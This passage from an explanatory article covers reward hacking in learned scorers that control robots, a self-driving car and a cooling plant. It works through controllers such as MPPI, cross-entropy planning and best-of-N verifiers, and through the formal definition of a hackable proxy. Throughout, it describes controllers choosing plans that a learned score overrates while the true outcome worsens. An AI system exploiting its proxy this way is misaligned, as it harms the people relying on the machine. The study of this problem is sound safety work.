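# Proxy-objective failures in learned reward models that control physical systems in real time

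## The control loop and the learned score

A controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine at a fixed interval. That interval, the control period, lasts milliseconds in a robot and minutes in the cooling plant of a large building. Some controllers follow fixed rules, as a thermostat does. Others predict the result of each of several possible actions, score each prediction, and carry out the action with the best score. When the goal is easy to measure, such as a room temperature, an engineer can write the scoring formula by hand. Nobody has a formula for "clear the table without breaking anything", so engineers fit a function to people's preferences, demonstrations or other recorded data. The fitted function is called a reward model, or scorer.

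A learned reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. The score can rise while the actual outcome gets worse, and a controller that picks whatever scores highest can cause this through its own choices. Researchers call this reward hacking. Much of the research on it concerns language models and simulated agents. Controlling a physical machine adds sensor errors, prediction errors and a deadline for every command.

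### One pass through the loop

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, built a physical robot system that could be instructed to open a drawer. It used a Franka Emika Panda arm mounted over an IKEA desk with two drawers and a cabinet.

Each pass through the control loop starts with four cameras, each delivering a color image of 64 by 64 pixels. The controller uses these images directly as its estimate of the situation, whereas many controllers explicitly compute quantities such as where the gripper is and how far the drawer is open. The controller then draws a batch of candidate plans, each a sequence of small gripper movements, and a learned video-prediction model generates the image that each plan would probably lead to. The reward model takes the starting image, the predicted image and the instruction,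 and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is that the change between the two images fulfills the instruction. The controller refines the best-scoring plans over a few rounds, and the arm carries out the winner. The cameras then take new images, and the loop can start again.

The arm opened the left drawer in 9 of 10 trials and the right drawer in 4 of 10. Across five instructions, it succeeded 66% of the time. The controller worked from pictures, predicted pictures and a score, and nothing in the loop measured the drawer itself.

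Systems differ in how much of a plan they execute before observing again. In Bakshi and Bose's simulations in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), the controller compares 256 candidate plans of 20 steps each, executes one action, and then plans again. The robots in *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) execute a whole chunk of actions, chosen using 24 predicted video frames, without checking the camera partway through, so a mistaken score controls the arm for longer when the chunk is longer.

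### State, policy and return

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error to collect more reward. The state is everything about the machine and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, the position of the drawer, and perhaps the friction in its rails. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors deliver, and it can leave out important information. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick and place several objects. The first and second picks may look nearly identical on camera although they mark different stages of the job, so a scorer without memory may give both the same value.

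A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. It may be a neural network that outputs an action in one step, or the entire procedure of predicting, scoring and choosing. A dynamics model predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. When it produces video, roboticists often call it a world model. A reward is the number assigned to a single step. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use *s* for a state or observation, *a* for an action, *r* for a reward and π for a policy.

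One step is rarely enough to judge a plan by, so planners add up rewards over a planning horizon of *H* steps. The sum is the return. For a candidate plan *A*, with predicted observations *o* and actions *a*, Bakshi and Bose write the learned return as

$$\hat{J}(A) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \hat{r}(o_h, a_h)$$

The hats mark learned quantities. Summing the true reward in the same way gives the true return *J*, which measures how well the plan serves the intended outcome. The controller usually has no access to *J*.

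Suppose one plan spends two steps reaching and gripping the handle and then pulls, for rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, while another hovers near the handle for 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The hovering plan leads after one step and after two, but the first plan has the higher total over three steps, 0.9 to 0.8. However, the controller ignores anything that happens beyond its planning horizon. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, a simulated one-legged hopper fell before the end of most runs when the controller searched hard, even though the controller scored its plans with the true reward. The 20-step return did not reflect the coming fall. Many training methods sum rewards over more steps and multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

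Nair and colleagues reduce the return to one term, the score of the predicted end state. This suits a task such as opening a drawer, but it cannot capture an instruction such as "close the drawer slowly", because the initial and final images do not show how the arm moved between them.

### Three ways to learn a reward

**Pairwise preferences.** People find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to put a number on either. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such comparisons into a reward for simulated robots. Their contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, a tie, or "can't compare". The link from clips to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the sums of the learned rewards over the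 two clips. The model then puts the probability that a person prefers clip 1 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the scores sum to 2 for the clip in which the drawer opens and to 1 for the clip in which the gripper slips off the handle, the formula gives a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, that a person picks the opening drawer. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is about 0.31 if the person picked the opening drawer and 1.31 if the person picked the slip. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when one clip is plainly better.

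The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 5 to both leaves it at 0.73. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, and the researchers had to normalize the learned rewards before using them. With only 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the hand-written true reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert to find a reward function under which the expert's choices score at least as well as the alternatives. Many reward functions can meet this condition, including one that gives zero reward to every behavior, so each method needs a further principle for choosing among them. Christiano and colleagues point out that people cannot demonstrate some behaviors, such as those of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues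 (2026) add in *Robometer* that most such methods need new expert demonstrations for every new task.

A less laborious way to use demonstrations is to label progress by elapsed time. If a recording ends in success, later frames are presumably closer to success than earlier ones, so frame 4 of 8 gets a progress label of 0.5. This scales to enormous datasets because no one has to label individual frames, but it builds into the reward the assumption that progress is steady. Zhang and colleagues object that real progress is uneven, since a robot may spend a long time aligning its gripper and then finish in an instant, and that a model that has learned to equate time with progress may fail to tell careful work from idling.

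Robometer, a reward model by Liang and colleagues, is built on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large collections of images and text that can answer questions about pictures. The underlying model has about four billion parameters. Robometer takes an instruction and a video and, for each frame, returns an estimate of progress between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete. Given a second video, it also predicts which one shows the task done better. Its training set holds more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body and combines progress labels based on elapsed time in successful runs with comparisons between successful and failed runs. To tie the score to the instruction, the team paired some videos with the wrong instruction and set their progress to zero. They also played stretches of video backward, with falling progress labels, to teach the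 model to recognize when a task is being undone.

Nair and colleagues had used a similar technique on a far smaller scale. They trained their reward model on 3,000 recorded episodes with 6,000 crowd-sourced descriptions, and some of the negative examples were ordinary episodes with the first and last images swapped. Without the swapped examples, average success on the physical arm fell from 66% to 36%, and the arm never opened the right drawer. Apparently, a reward model trained only to match objects with words can reward the presence of a drawer rather than its motion.

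Other designs require less of the model or skip the training. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a vision-language model that gives one grade from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt. *D&A* (2026) uses prompting without training and has the model write out what complete success would look like before it grades the video. This addresses a problem with earlier prompting methods, which often credited failed attempts with progress.

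### Training with the score and deciding with it

A reward model can be used at two different times in robotics, and the literature often fails to distinguish them. When it is used in training, the reward model grades attempts while a policy is learning, and the finished policy then runs without it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a drawer-opening policy in simulation against Robometer's success score. They then ran the policy on a physical Franka arm with no further training, and it chose movements from its observations without Robometer. Liang and colleagues trained on the physical robot instead. Their software graded stored attempts separately from the robot's motion, so the arm never had to wait for the large model that did the grading. Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes of robot time.

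In decision-time use, the scorer stays in the control loop and ranks the options each time the controller makes a choice. Nair and colleagues' drawer-opening arm worked this way, as do Bakshi and Bose's simulated planners, which use a small Bradley-Terry network as the scorer. In a recent example, *Learning What Actions Change*, five saved copies of a policy from different points in its training each propose a chunk of actions, a world model generates a video for each proposal, and a learned success estimator scores the videos. On a simulated UR5e arm, choosing a proposal at random succeeded 46.7% of the time, and choosing by score succeeded 60.0%. With the same proposals and scorer, a world model trained to respond more faithfully to small changes in the actions raised the success rate to 68.3%, so the benefit of scoring depends on the predictions being scored.

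The presence of a world model does not show whether a system uses its learned score to plan or to train a policy. *RISE* (2026) has the parts a planner needs, a dynamics model that predicts future frames and a value model that rates them, but it uses the ratings to train a policy.

An error in a score used during training becomes part of the policy, where engineers can look for it before anyone deploys the machine. When the scorer runs at decision time, it is applied to situations that no one has examined, and its errors become motion within one control period. Zhang and colleagues note that a large vision-language model may be practical for grading recordings but is hard to query at every control step. They also argue that planning needs a better-behaved score. A model that reliably recognizes an open drawer may still be useless to a planner if its score stays flat until the drawer is open,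 or jumps with small changes in the picture, because the planner needs a score that shows which of several half-finished attempts is heading the right way.

### Limited data, unlimited search

Christiano and colleagues turned to learned rewards partly because hand-written ones often produce behavior that satisfies the formula without doing what people want. Learned rewards still have this problem, because a reward model is reliable, at best, near the few examples it was trained on. For one version of the simulated drawer task, Bakshi and Bose labeled 300 pairs of clips by hand. The reward model then scores 256 candidate plans at each of 150 steps, or 38,400 plans per episode. Liang and colleagues observe that reward models in use often have to score recordings unlike their training data, such as odd failures from a robot's own exploration.

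Bakshi and Bose call a robot that plans against a learned reward "an optimizer pointed at a proxy". Its controller keeps the plans with the highest scores, and a plan can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. If one plan is worth 5 but scores 4.5, and another is worth 4 but scores 5, the controller picks the worse one. The more candidates it scores, the more chances there are for an overrated plan to turn up.

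## How a controller picks an action by scoring predictions

Controllers differ in how many candidates they score and how they use the scores. A car planner may compare a hundred paths and follow the best one, while a robot planner may blend thousands of random plans into an average that it never scored. A very large scoring model may have time to rate only 16 actions before the robot has to move. These choices determine how directly an error in the score affects the machine's movement.

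### Generate, filter and score

Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, tested a planner called DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues wrote the easier parts of the planner by hand and used machine learning only for the scoring (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The car uses the learned score at every decision.

The planner receives a processed description of the scene from other software, which locates the car on a detailed map and reduces each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian to a type, a box and a speed. A hand-written generator then produces 50 to 150 possible paths. They differ mainly in speed, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to moderate acceleration at 1.5 m/s². Every path returns to the planned route, so the scorer cannot select one that leaves it for good.

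A safety filter outside the reward model then removes actions it classifies as unsafe. For each path, the filter calculates what would happen if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles braked hard at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever shrink below 1.5 meters. A path that passes leaves the car a safe way to stop one second later, when the planner will have chosen again. This guarantee holds only as long as other drivers behave no worse than in the calculation.

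The scorer needs to know where everyone else will be. DriveIRL predicts this with simple hand-written models. Other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance from the car ahead, and pedestrians continue at their present velocity. From these predictions and the path itself, the software calculates six groups of features:

- the time to a collision
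- the distance and speed relative to the vehicle ahead
- the greatest jerk, meaning how abruptly the acceleration changes
- the greatest sideways acceleration
- the fit with the car's last second of motion
- compliance with the speed limit

A network of about 88,700 parameters turns each group into a number between −1 and 1 and adds up the numbers with learned weights. The sum is the path's reward *r*.

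The network learned its weights from about 556 hours of driving by skilled humans in Las Vegas. To choose among the reward functions that fit this driving, the team used the principle of maximum entropy, which favors the most spread-out probabilities that still fit the demonstrations. If *T* is the set of candidate paths, the probability that the expert picks path τ* is

$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{e^{r(\tau^*)}}{\sum_{\tau \in T} e^{r(\tau)}}$$

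With only two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If three paths score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of *P*, the probability given to the path the human took. It is 1.41 if the human took the second path and 0.41 if the human took the first. Phan-Minh and colleagues multiply the penalty by (1 − *P*)², which changes these figures to 0.80 and 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the scenes where the network disagrees with the driver. This matters because almost 90% of the recorded scenes show the car going straight, and nearly 30% show it standing still.

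The human's exact path is almost never among the candidates, so the team removed possibly unsafe candidates and then treated the closest remaining one as the human's choice. When they skipped the removal step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036, because the closest match to a safe human path can end too near another car.

To find out what the scorer relied on, the team removed one group of features at a time and retrained. They tested each version on 1,000 recorded scenes, in which the simulated car drove for ten seconds among vehicles that replayed their recorded movements.

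| Features | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six groups | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| Without time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| Without distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
| Without the last second of motion | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |

Removing the time to collision raised the collision rate far more than removing any other feature. The network still saw the same good driving, but without this input it could no longer represent the reason for much of it. Removing the jerk feature showed that a planner can move closer to its demonstrations and yet drive less safely. The car's average distance from the human's path fell slightly, from 2.29 to 2.20, but its safety score also fell, from 0.925 to 0.863.

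The replayed vehicles could not react, so a car that slowed down more than the original driver might be hit from behind. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore regard their simulated safety scores as a lower bound. On a separate set of 3,000 scenes, adding the safety filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001, but the car made slightly less progress along the route.

On the Strip, a trained operator sat in the car, ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behavior. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, with no interventions for that reason. The test's rules required all the other takeovers, for example at construction zones. The test shows that a learned scorer can run a car in heavy traffic, but fewer than 20 miles of driving is far too little to measure how often it makes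 a dangerous mistake.

### Averaging many random plans

A programmer can list the few sensible options for a car that stays in its lane. Many machines have too many possible movements to list, so their controllers sample movements at random. Most such controllers use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a short time ahead, executes only the beginning of the plan, and plans again from the new situation.

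A common version is Model Predictive Path Integral control, or MPPI. *Sampling at Scale* (2026), which applies it to planning for several agents, sets out the basic step. The controller begins with a nominal plan, a list of commands *u*. It adds random noise ε to the commands to produce *K* variants, predicts the course of each with a dynamics model, and scores it. Each variant then receives a weight, and the controller adds the weighted average of the noise to the nominal plan. With Ĵ for a plan's learned return, the two formulas are

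$$w_k = \frac{e^{\hat{J}_k/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat{J}_j/\lambda}}, \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\epsilon_t^{(k)}$$

λ is the temperature. A low λ puts nearly all the weight on the best-scoring plan, while a high λ weights all plans almost equally. Its name and notation vary between papers. *Real-Time, Energy-Efficient, Sampling-Based Optimal Control via FPGA Acceleration* (2026) calls λ the "temperature", while *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) calls it the inverse temperature. *Sampling at Scale* replaces 1/λ with α. All three papers use costs, where lower is better, so their exponents have a minus sign.

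Suppose a controller compares four plans for moving a robot arm to a drawer handle. The nominal plan keeps the gripper still, and each variant starts with a different sideways movement, where positive numbers mean movement to the right.

| Plan | First movement | Score | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 mm | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| B | +2 mm | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
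| C | −4 mm | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| D | −8 mm | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |

With equal weights, the movements would cancel and the gripper would not move. At a temperature λ of 1, it moves 2.0 mm to the right, and at 0.1 it moves 7.8 mm. As λ approaches zero, the command approaches plan A's 10 mm.

Suppose the scorer has overrated plan A, whose correct score is 0.5. With that score, the gripper would have moved 0.7 mm at the higher temperature and 2.0 mm at the lower one. The error therefore shifts the command by about 1.2 mm at the higher temperature and 5.8 mm at the lower one. A low temperature helps when the scorer is accurate, but it also passes on more of the error when the scorer is wrong. With a learned score, searching harder can lower the true return.

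The planner's action depends only on the differences between scores relative to the temperature, λ. It therefore doesn't matter that comparisons don't determine the scores' zero point, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. A temperature of 0.1 means little without knowing the scale of the scores, and engineers who retrain a scorer can change how strongly the planner favors high scores without changing the planner's settings. Bakshi and Bose guard against this by standardizing their scorer's output.

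The weights also solve an optimization problem, as Bakshi and Bose point out. They maximize

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \hat{J}_k - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the weights have moved from equal shares. The temperature is the price of moving. In the example, the divergence is 0.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.77 at 0.1. It can't exceed 1.39, the value when one of the four plans has all the weight.

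Williams and colleagues ran MPPI on a one-fifth-scale physical car on a dirt track. They wrote the cost function by hand and used it at each decision. A graphics processor simulated a few thousand plans at a time, each two to three seconds long, and the controller issued 40 to 60 commands per second. Simulating 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds at 40 commands per second takes about 4.8 million calculations of the car's motion every second. The car covered over 100 kilometers in more than 1,700 laps.

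Some of their additions address problems that any such controller would meet on hardware. Random sampling makes the commands chatter, so a filter smooths them before they reach the steering. After each command, the controller starts the next round from the unused part of its plan. This saves computation but can keep the controller near an outdated plan when a bump throws the car off course, so a few samples (fewer than 1%) ignore the old plan and start from zero.

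Bakshi and Bose instead center the noise on a base policy, the behavior from which the search starts. They copy this policy from demonstrations, so the candidates resemble behavior that already works. The amount of noise determines how far the candidates can stray from the base policy.

MPPI scores individual plans, then sends out their average without scoring it. If one good plan passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, their average can run straight into it. In the simulations by Bakshi and Bose, averaging did little harm. The averaged plan's true return was at most 0.05 standard deviations below the average true return of the plans that went into it, except in a window-opening task, where the gap was 0.15.

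The cross-entropy method instead uses the scores to refine a distribution of plans. The controller draws a batch of plans from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones, called the elites. It then fits a new distribution to the elites, using their average as the center and their spread as the width, and draws the next batch from that. After a few rounds, the distribution has narrowed around high-scoring plans. The drawer-opening arm built by Nair and colleagues refined its plans this way.

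If the method keeps two of the four example plans, it keeps A and B. The next batch then centers on +6 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and the leftward movements of C and D become rare. Plan A's score could be 1.0 or 100 without changing this result, because the method uses only the order of the scores and treats a narrow win the same as a clear one. Using a smaller share of elites and more rounds makes the search stronger.

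### Choosing the best of N actions

The simplest way to add a learned scorer to an existing robot is to generate several actions with the robot's policy and execute the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-*N* selection, and the scorer is often called a verifier. When the candidates are whole plans, the method is the limit of MPPI as the temperature falls to zero.

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) applied it to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a robot movement. Because running such a large model many times would be slow, RoboMonkey samples only a few actions from it, fits a bell curve to their positions and rotations, and draws further candidates from the curve with almost no extra computation. A majority vote among the original samples decides whether the gripper opens or closes. A verifier with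 seven billion parameters then scores each candidate, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one.

Unlike the planners above, RoboMonkey does not predict the future. Its verifier evaluates a proposed movement using only the current image and the instruction. *Learning What Actions Change* adds prediction to the same scheme by generating videos.

Kwok and colleagues trained the verifier on 20 million comparisons without asking anyone for a preference. They took recordings of people guiding a robot, had the policy suggest alternative actions for the recorded situations, and labeled whichever action was closer to the human's as better. They then trained the verifier using the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra term for how much closer the better action was. These labels are easy to produce, but they only measure closeness to what the human did. If a cup can be gripped equally well from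 either side, the grip the human didn't use is labeled as worse.

On a physical WidowX arm, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials on tasks with new objects, instructions or surroundings, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. OpenVLA failed every time at putting a banana into a yellow basket because it couldn't tell the two yellow objects apart. On more familiar tasks in simulation, the verifier raised the success rate by 9 percentage points to 47.5%.

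Adding a scorer does not always help. The team also paired OpenVLA with V-GPS, an earlier method that ranks actions using a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. With V-GPS, the physical arm succeeded in 30% of trials, two fewer successes than without a scorer. That gap is too small to mean much by itself, but V-GPS also did worse than plain OpenVLA in simulation.

Kwok and colleagues also measured how much sampling more candidates could help. The distance between the best candidate and the human's action shrank steadily as they sampled more, by 59% at 10,000 candidates. They identified the best candidate by comparing each one directly with the recorded human action. A robot at work has no such recording and must rely on its verifier, so these results assume more accurate selection than can be expected of a learned verifier.

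### Forecasting energy use in a cooling plant

The cooling plant of a large building changes slowly enough for a controller to search much more widely. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, tested a learned controller called BCOOLER at a university and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

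Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines are running. An action consists of 12 settings, including target temperatures and which equipment to switch on. The controller samples 100,000 actions within fixed limits on the settings. For each one, a group of neural networks forecasts the plant's average power use over a period ahead and the highest or lowest values that 24 monitored quantities would reach. The forecast covers what happens if the plant takes that action now and then runs as usual, so BCOOLER doesn't have to search through sequences of actions.

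The networks in the group have the same design but started training from different random values and saw the data in a different order. Where the data say little, their forecasts tend to disagree. Let μ be the average forecast and σ the disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, with the subscript *E* for energy and *c* for a monitored quantity that must stay below a limit *u*. BCOOLER normally chooses

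$$a_t = \arg\min_a \left[\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

If α = 1, an action with a forecast of 400 kW and a disagreement of 30 scores 430, while one with a forecast of 410 kW and a disagreement of 5 scores 415. The controller picks the second action, although its forecast is worse. A large search tends to select forecasts that are low by mistake, and the penalty counters this only when the networks disagree about those mistakes. On a small share of decisions, the sign of the penalty flips, and the controller favors uncertain actions to collect data about them. The team retrained the networks every day.

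BCOOLER's reward is the negative of the plant's metered energy use, so unlike the other rewards in this section, it did not have to be learned from people's judgments. The controller learned to forecast that energy use. Meter readings reveal a wrong forecast within hours, and the next day's training can correct it. A model that scores how well a table has been cleared cannot be checked against a meter.

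The networks were trained on records from Trane's older, rule-based controller, which had run the plants before and had hardly varied its settings. As a result, they learned to ignore the action and predict energy use from the weather and other conditions alone. Their average error was low, but the forecasts were useless to a controller, which has to compare different actions under the same conditions. The team began to test the networks by changing one setting, such as a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected.

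In the live tests, BCOOLER and Trane's controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The team discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the comfort and equipment limits about as often as Trane's controller. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the comparison took place on working plants and against a controller that Trane had tuned beforehand. The team had no time to test versions with parts removed, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from the wide search or from the penalty on disagreement.

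Energy use captures only part of what a building manager wants, so the rest has to be expressed as limits. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the monitored quantities. Managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every rule in advance. In some cases, their rules together left no permitted action.

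### Planning against preferences

In 2026, two groups of researchers each built a controller that uses a reward learned from people's preferences and searches at every decision for actions that maximize it. Bakshi and Bose wanted to measure the damage that this search can do. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, wanted a controller that could learn to drive without crashing first. They tested their method, DROPJ, with real users in a simulated car-racing game.

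DROPJ first learns a world model from recordings of past driving. A user then drives in this learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes mistakes, which are harmless there. Afterward the user watches pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each is safe. If both are, the user picks the better one. These answers train a reward model. During a race, the controller uses both models to pick the best of a batch of random action sequences, then executes the first few actions of that sequence before planning again.

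The training label depends on the reason for a choice. If only one clip is unsafe, the safe clip gets a target probability of, say, 1. If both are safe and the user merely prefers one, the preferred clip gets 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores gives a probability of 0.75, whereas a target of 1 keeps pushing the scores apart, so safety counts for more in the reward. Two unsafe clips get a target of 0.5, however, which pulls their scores together even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a long slide off the track. Labels based on several reasons, ranked by severity, can separate grass from collisions.

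Kazantzidis and colleagues found that these reasons can make the driving safer in the respects that users named, though sometimes slower or less safe in other ways. They also offer a proof that the learned reward will prioritize safety. The proof shows that safety labels have more influence on the network while its predictions are uncertain, but it sets no upper limit on the score of an unsafe plan the controller might find.

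ReQueST, an earlier method introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), searched for such plans in advance. It generated imaginary episodes, and a simulated user labeled each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Some were the episodes that the current reward model scored highest, so the user could correct overrated behavior before the controller acted on it. In a simulated navigation task, the resulting controller never entered an unsafe state, while controllers trained with older methods failed in 75% of runs.

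Kazantzidis and colleagues object that generating these episodes takes a lot of computation and makes the user wait repeatedly. Letting the user drive is faster, but the clips then show mistakes that a person thought of, and a planner may find others.

Another planner from 2026, UBP2, combines preference learning with the cross-entropy method. According to Bakshi and Bose, it plans optimistically to collect labels, much as BCOOLER sometimes favors uncertain actions. This makes sense while people are available to label the results, but a robot at work needs to avoid uncertain actions.

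### Options and time

The four main designs search very different numbers of options, and the cost of a single score explains much of the difference.

| Controller | Learned parts | Options per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | Scorer | 50–150 paths | 0.2-second steps in replay tests |
| MPPI car of Williams and colleagues | None in the score, which is hand-written | A few thousand plans | 17–25 milliseconds |
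| RoboMonkey | Policy and verifier | 16 actions | About 650 milliseconds |
| BCOOLER | Forecasts of energy use and of monitored quantities | 100,000 actions | Up to 1 minute out of every 5 |

The small car, which uses a simple cost formula, scores about 48,000 plans per second. BCOOLER needs to score about 1,700 actions per second to finish within its one-minute limit. RoboMonkey's verifier scores roughly 25 per second on a high-end graphics processor, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit tasks that need rapid control. A scorer that processes images and language will therefore probably evaluate only a few candidates, unless engineers make it smaller or give the robot more time.

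The number of options a controller considers is an imperfect guide to how strongly it searches. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts from only five plans, suggested by a policy, and improves each by gradient ascent, which changes the actions slightly in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 9,216 for the MPPI planner it replaced. Across 24 simulated control tasks, the method improved considerably on the policy alone and could outperform planners that rely on sampling. Its reward model had learned to predict the simulator's own reward, not human preferences.

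Gradient-based planning increases the predicted score whether the increase reflects a better outcome or a flaw in the model, so optimizing just five plans can exploit errors that thousands of conservative random samples would miss. Spieler and Behnke subtract a penalty where several learned value estimates disagree, because a planner can easily reach situations that were missing from the training data. BCOOLER also penalizes disagreement when choosing among 100,000 candidates.

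## When a score stands in for the outcome, and when that counts as failure

Every learned scorer overrates some plans. A robot can still do better with the scorer than without it if its gains on other plans outweigh its losses on those. A definition of reward hacking therefore has to separate tolerable errors from errors that make optimizing the score worse than not optimizing at all. Under the strictest definition, a proxy is hackable if it could ever mislead any optimizer, which is true of nearly every proxy. A more practical definition compares the optimized controller with a reference behavior.

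### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if a rise in its expected return can never come with a fall in the expected true return. Let *J*(π) be the true return that a policy π earns on average, and Ĵ(π) its average proxy return, whether the proxy is learned or hand-written. The proxy is hackable if the robot could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

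$$\hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

One example is a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms scores higher but is worth less |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic outscores the other two rooms by 1 to 0 but is worth 1 against their 2 |
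| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | No choice of rooms scores higher but is worth less |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen by 2 to 1 but are worth 2.5 against its 3 |

The owner can forget to mention the kitchen without harm, but forgetting both the kitchen and the bedroom causes harm. Treating all rooms as equal is harmless unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail that remains.

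Even the first row of the table assumes that the robot always does exactly what it has chosen. Suppose one robot cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing on the others. Its average proxy return and average true return are both 0.5. A second robot cleans only the kitchen every day, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, even though its true return is lower. Many learned policies choose partly at random, so mixtures like this are normal.

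Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. A policy's average return is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the reward for each combination times how often the policy meets it. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function is a slope across the space of points. If the proxy and the true reward slope in different directions, some small change in policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. No such change exists if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same value. However, a designer would need to know the true ranking already to build the first kind of proxy, and the second kind gives no basis for choosing between policies.

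The proof applies to any set of policies that fills some volume in this space, however small. Examples include the set of all policies that come close to the proxy's maximum and the set of all nearly deterministic policies, which almost always take the same action in the same situation.

A useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies, with one exception. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified that exception as the case where the frequencies of all the listed policies lie on a single line. But knowing that such a proxy exists does not help an engineer find it, and a planner that draws a new batch of random plans at every step never chooses from the same list twice.

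Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no optimizer would find the policies it misranks. For example, it hardly matters if a dishwashing robot's reward undervalues solving climate change, because the robot will not learn to do that. They suggest two looser versions, one that ignores small losses of true return and one that counts how many pairs of policies the proxy misranks. They still regard learned rewards as almost certainly hackable, and advise engineers to use them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate the policy before deployment. This advice doesn't fit a scorer inside the control loop well, because the scorer keeps ranking new plans after validation ends.

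### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

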